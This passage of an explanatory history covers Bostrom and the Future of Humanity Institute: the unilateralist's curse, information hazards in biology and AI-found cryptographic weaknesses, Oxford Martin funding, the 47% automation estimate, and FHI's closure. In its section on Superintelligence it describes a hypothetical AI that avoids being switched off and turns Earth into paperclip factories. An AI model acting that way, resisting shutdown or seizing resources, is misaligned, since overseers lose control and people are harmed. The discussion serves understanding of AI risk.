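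If publishing would be harmful, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the paper's model, nobody is selfish or biased towards publishing, and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value of publishing is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of estimating that it is positive. The chance of publication is then about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

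Their historical examples are less clear-cut. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

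They suggest three remedies. People can share their evidence and discuss it, but if the dispute is about releasing information, sharing it may be what worries them. Each person can also allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic in the group. In a version of the model where harmful and beneficial steps are equally likely, each of two people should publish only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1.

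Or they can keep their own opinion but let the group decide, by following existing rules, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. Scientists have agreed on a new procedure before. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different sources, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February.

The main objection is that lone dissenters have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most of the people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such a vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They also argue that lone action may have helped in the past because people were too deferential for other reasons. This may no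 longer be true in science, which now rewards originality.

A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes this last reply. It argues that punishment, tribal loyalty and lost funding still discourage dissent, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The post recommends arguing about specific harms instead. One reader answered that technology increasingly has irreversible global effects, which makes history a poor guide.

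Another pointed out that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good, and that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had been involved in what the papers revealed. This is a better defence of the model, but it also narrows the principle, because people have much less reason to defer to a group that has something to hide.

### Biology after 2011

Biosecurity researchers took up Bostrom's term. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), which had four authors from FHI, used his definition and argued that both openness and secrecy can backfire. In 2013, for example, some scientists reported what they believed was a new type of a dangerous toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin for it. Withholding the sequence also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained samples, they found that existing antitoxins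 worked.

A dispute over bird flu research began in 2011, the year Bostrom's paper came out. A US advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how the virus might spread more easily. Opponents feared that the results would help someone make a weapon, while supporters thought the results would help health agencies spot dangerous natural strains. Lewis and colleagues consider the argument largely unresolved. They think secrecy can hinder defence against the natural virus, so it is not automatically the cautious choice.

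They recommend looking for hazards before the research starts, asking how much the results would help well-meaning and malicious people, and releasing them in the way that puts malicious people at the greatest disadvantage. Publishing an easy result does little harm if the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled people, who would probably discover it themselves, but even an easy result may be worth withholding if there are many unskilled attackers.

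Attention hazards create a problem for anyone who writes about this subject. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) deliberately omits citations from one paragraph because, according to a note, every link to a public hazard makes it easier to find. Without citations, readers can't easily check the paragraph's claims.

### Cryptography in 2026

AI companies now face similar decisions about publishing what their models discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on two encryption-related algorithms. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

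Anthropic and OpenAI handled a later discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which they described as no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and consulted the US government on what to disclose, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. This is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend, since neither company decided alone.

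In Bostrom's terms, the companies withheld the data but released the idea. Attackers now know that there are weaknesses and that AI can find them. The companies could hardly avoid this, because they also wanted everyone else to replace the old cryptography quickly.

Their secrecy also led to rumours online. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reports that nobody had revealed which standards were affected or how badly. One rumour was that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. More detail might have calmed people, but it might also have helped attackers.

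People also disagreed about whether the research should continue. The US government had asked the companies to pause it, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that careful disclosure is essential but slowing discovery is a mistake (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She wrote that the field gets much of its strength from open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her also have an interest in continuing the research.

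Bostrom's case for a leader to slow down applies only if its rivals are well behind. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others may be close to doing the same, which supports Goldwasser's position. But intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work, so the research could speed up a rival. Keeping the results secret for even a few months gives people time to replace vulnerable systems. Stopping the research is harder to justify, because defenders would be slower to learn which systems are vulnerable.

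## The money, staff and results of the Oxford Martin programme

On 26 August 2010, five months before the Winter Intelligence Conference, the Oxford Martin School announced in *New integrative research to be developed on future technologies* (2010) that it would fund a second research group under Bostrom. The School had also paid for FHI's start. The new group would study how radical technologies might change society, starting with the long-term future of computing, rapid technological change and existential risks. Bostrom would direct it with Bill Roscoe, a computer scientist who co-directed the School's Institute for the Future of Computing. The physicist David Deutsch, from Oxford's Centre for Quantum Computation, would be senior adviser.

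The School almost certainly funded Bostrom's programme separately from its matched-funding round, which ended the same year. In March 2009 James Martin had offered $50 million if other donors would give as much within a year. According to the Oxford Martin School, 30 donors together did, and the money went to 19 projects. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists 15 new institutes and programmes, plus new projects at four existing institutes, which makes 19 without Bostrom's programme. Roscoe's institute was one of the 19.

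The programme started in 2011, in September according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. The Oxford Martin School's grant ended in 2015, according to the School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study of the influence of Bostrom's work, gives 2005 as the year he began directing both FHI and the programme. That is right for FHI but about six years too early for the programme.

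### What the School paid

Sandberg gives the sums in a footnote to his final report. The yearly averages below count each calendar year as a full one.

| Source of money | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The School's direct funding of FHI | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | £0.19m |
| The School's grant for the programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | £0.40m |
| The programme's grant plus £225,000 from a private donor | 2012–2014 | £1.425m | £0.48m |

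The School's support seems to have doubled, but the dates are uncertain. If the £1.2m had to last from September 2011 into 2015, it averaged closer to £0.3m a year.

The new grant also partly replaced the old one. The School stopped funding FHI directly in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. So even on Sandberg's dates, the School's funding for Bostrom's researchers rose by about £0.21m a year rather than £0.40m.

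FHI also had other funders. Private donors had given about as much as the School in 2008–09, and the insurance company Amlin contributed £0.9m from 2013 to 2016. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes. Sandberg reckons that FHI got 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016 from the School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His split omits the European money that paid for the early enhancement work, so the School's share was probably somewhat lower.

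### Who worked on the programme

In January 2012 the programme advertised the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on "Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI", named after a technology investor. The postholder would study the long-term future of machine intelligence, including its risks, current technical developments and foundations, but not build AI applications. Computer science, mathematics and philosophy were suitable backgrounds. The post lasted three years and paid £29,099 to £39,107 a year, according to the copy of the advertisement in ISPR Presence News' *Job* (2012). FHI's 2009 advertisement had offered a two-year post at almost the same salary and had not mentioned AI.

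Sandberg forwarded the advertisement to a mailing list in Oxford (Sandberg, 2012). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the programme's academic project manager, had signed it. He also helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge that year and became its founding executive director.

The fellowship went to Daniel Dewey, whose title appears in the contributor note of an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The post was named after Tamas, so he may well have paid for some or all of it. But Sandberg does not name the donor who gave the programme £225,000, and there is no good evidence that it was Tamas.

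It is harder to tell who else was on the programme's payroll, because it shared a director, a building and a faculty with FHI.

| Person | Work | Connection with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Project management | Its academic project manager by January 2012 |
| Daniel Dewey | AI safety, from 2012 | Held a fellowship advertised as part of it |
| Carl Frey | Technology and employment | The School lists his research among its results |
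| Vincent Müller | Philosophy of AI | Joined FHI because of it, according to Sandberg |
| Anders Sandberg | Several subjects | The university describes him as a fellow of both it and FHI |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety, from 2011 | Unclear |

The *Timeline* dates both Armstrong's arrival as a research fellow and the start of the programme to September 2011, so it is plausible, but not established, that the programme paid him. Its 2013 date for Müller looks too late, since Sandberg places him at an FHI seminar in May 2012.

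The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology also advertised a James Martin Postdoctoral Research Fellowship, with a deadline of Monday 9 April, which matches the 2012 calendar. The fellow would study the social, economic and strategic effects of new technology for one year full-time or two years part-time. Possible subjects included machine intelligence, biosecurity and surveillance. Frey, an economist, would have been a natural choice, but it is unclear whether he got this job.

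The programme advertised for an AI researcher, but its publications covered a wider range of subjects. They include papers on patents and brands, Deutsch's work on constructor theory (an attempt to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible), and a book on nanotechnology by Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011. Some titles, including "The Unilateralist's Curse", also appear on the School's page for FHI, so readers can't tell from the lists which grant paid for which work.

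### Seventy occupations and the 47% figure

The programme's best-known research on employment came out in September 2013. Frey and Maike Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department, estimated in "The Future of Employment" that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation.

With advice from AI experts, they labelled 70 occupations as either automatable or not. They used US labour statistics to measure how much each occupation relied on nine relevant skills, such as manual dexterity, social perceptiveness and originality. They then used these examples to train a Gaussian process classifier, a program based on the assumption that occupations with similar skills probably have similar labels. Its predictions are less certain for occupations unlike those in the examples. They used it to estimate the probability that each occupation was automatable. The 47% is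 the share of workers in occupations rated high risk.

The classifier's results could also differ from the experts' labels, because it treated those labels as uncertain. The experts had labelled waiters as non-automatable, but the classifier rated them as automatable. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects* cites the tablets that some American restaurants now use for ordering as partial support for the classifier. This support is very limited, since tablets can take orders but waiters also carry food.

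Frey and Osborne also hid some of the labels and found that the classifier could predict them accurately from the others. The university fairly describes this as evidence that the results were at least self-consistent. The test shows that the experts' labels followed a pattern, but not that the experts were right about what machines would be able to do. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about which skills are hard to automate, the classifier would learn the mistake and apply it to the rest of the economy.

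Sandberg calls the 47% claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)". The figure is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology could automate, not a forecast of job losses, since employers may not use a machine that costs more than a worker. It also leaves out any new jobs that automation creates. The World Bank extended the analysis and found that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible to automation, but that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect.

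Another problem is that the method rates whole occupations. If a million people work as bookkeepers and the classifier rates bookkeeping as high risk, all million count towards the total, including those who spend most of their week advising clients. Later studies for the OECD and the German labour ministry therefore looked at what people do in individual jobs. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that only 5% of occupations could be fully automated, but that machines could do at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations. This looks much more like a change in what most people do at work than mass replacement.

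The paper was still very influential. President Obama's economic advisers combined its scores with wage data, and a review for the British government cited it. A BBC web tool that let people look up the risk to their own occupation got 1.3 million views on its first day. The university compiled these examples to demonstrate the value of its research, so they are better evidence of how widely the paper was used than of whether people were right to use it.

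Employment figures can't easily settle whether the 47% was correct, because a job can be automatable for years before anyone automates it. Frey and Osborne's results also suggested that highly educated workers, and those whose work needs originality, were safer than others. That finding has held up poorly, because AI is now good at advanced mathematics and programming, which both require education and often originality. Osborne warned a parliamentary committee in 2016 that even creative jobs might be at risk in the long term.

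This research continued after the programme ended. It led to a separate Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment, later the Programme on the Future of Work, which the bank Citi supported, according to the Oxford Martin School (2019).

### *Superintelligence* and its reception

The programme's work on AI included "The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions", in which Armstrong and colleagues studied what forecasters could learn from earlier claims about AI. This mattered to FHI because its own surveys relied on dates that experts predicted, and readers need to know how accurate experts have been to judge those dates.

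Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, is much better known. The School counts it as one of the programme's main results. This is only partly fair, because Bostrom began the book before the programme existed and finished it during the grant period.

The book's case for worry depends on two claims from a 2012 paper by Bostrom. The first is that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so an extremely clever machine could still pursue a worthless goal. The second is that very different goals can require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom's famous example is an AI with the job of increasing a factory's output of paperclips. If it became powerful enough, it might turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. It could do this without disliking people, simply because it had a use for the materials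 they depend on.

Bostrom also wanted people to work on control before they built the machine. In a fable that Ough retells from the book, some sparrows look for an owl's egg to raise a strong helper. One of them warns that they should first learn to tame an owl, but the others don't listen.

*Superintelligence* became a New York Times bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risk. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

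The School credits Bostrom's book with helping to change how the world saw AI. The School had funded Bostrom and so had an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. The timing also helped, because AI programs for particular tasks were improving quickly, which made human-level AI seem closer to people who had never read Bostrom.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had organised the 2012 conference on the impacts of AGI with Bostrom, was less impressed by Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In a review with the same title (Goertzel, 2015), he agreed that superintelligence was possible and would probably follow human-level AI within years. He found little conceptually new in the book, since Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all of its core ideas, but he thought Bostrom had presented them far more systematically.

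Goertzel's main objection was that Bostrom's arguments show that a disaster is possible, but Bostrom often discusses it as if they showed it was likely. Even a small chance of extinction is a good reason to study the problem. But Goertzel also took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation, and perhaps restricting advanced AI to a small group of government-approved researchers. This could delay or prevent a lot of good, so anyone proposing it needs a better idea of how likely the disaster is.

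Goertzel also complained that Bostrom treated the dangers of one design, a machine that maximises a reward whatever the reward is for, as the dangers of AI in general. Drexler, who was at FHI, made a related criticism in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many tasks don't need a system with goals of its own, and that companies were more likely to develop a range of AI services.

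Today's AI doesn't settle this dispute. According to Ough, every major language model depends on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method two former FHI researchers helped create. Developers reward the model for responses that people prefer. Rewards have therefore become important in building AI, which supports Bostrom's focus on them. But a model that learned from rewards does not necessarily have reward as its goal, and Goertzel's question about how far the argument extends is still a good one.

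### Bigger grants and the end of FHI

The School's grant ended in 2015, just as other funders became much more interested. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with risks from technology. Most of it was for a new AI strategy research centre under Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1m grant to FHI and CSER, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, and predicts that FHI would become the largest institute in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. Bostrom also won €2 million from the European Research Council for research on decisions under deep uncertainty.

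Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, then became FHI's most important funder. It gave £1.6m in 2017 and, with its partner Good Ventures, promised up to £13.3m in 2018. The larger gift was about 11 times the School's grant for the programme and the biggest in the philosophy faculty's history. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), only £6m was committed up front, and some of the rest depended on recruiting staff.

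FHI grew to about 40 people shortly before the pandemic. The faculty's limited capacity to process appointments had already slowed hiring, and in 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds, with occasional exceptions. FHI could not use a large part of the 2018 gift, although it had once struggled to pay four salaries.

Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy for "gradual suffocation". By FHI administrators' count, it once took 308 emails to get access to a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. The delays also affected FHI's research. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, told Ough that he was offered money to expand it but that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept.

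FHI's own staff thought the institute was partly to blame. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed the programme in 2012, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. Cotton-Barratt thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty's chair declined to comment when Ough approached him, so the public record comes mostly from people who worked at FHI.

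In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. The *Timeline* presents this controversy as a cause of FHI's closure. It may have made the institute harder to defend, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier, and many of the staff had already left. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had become an independent organisation in 2021.

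In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The university acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" and said that it regularly reviewed how best to organise its research, but gave no more specific reason for the closure.
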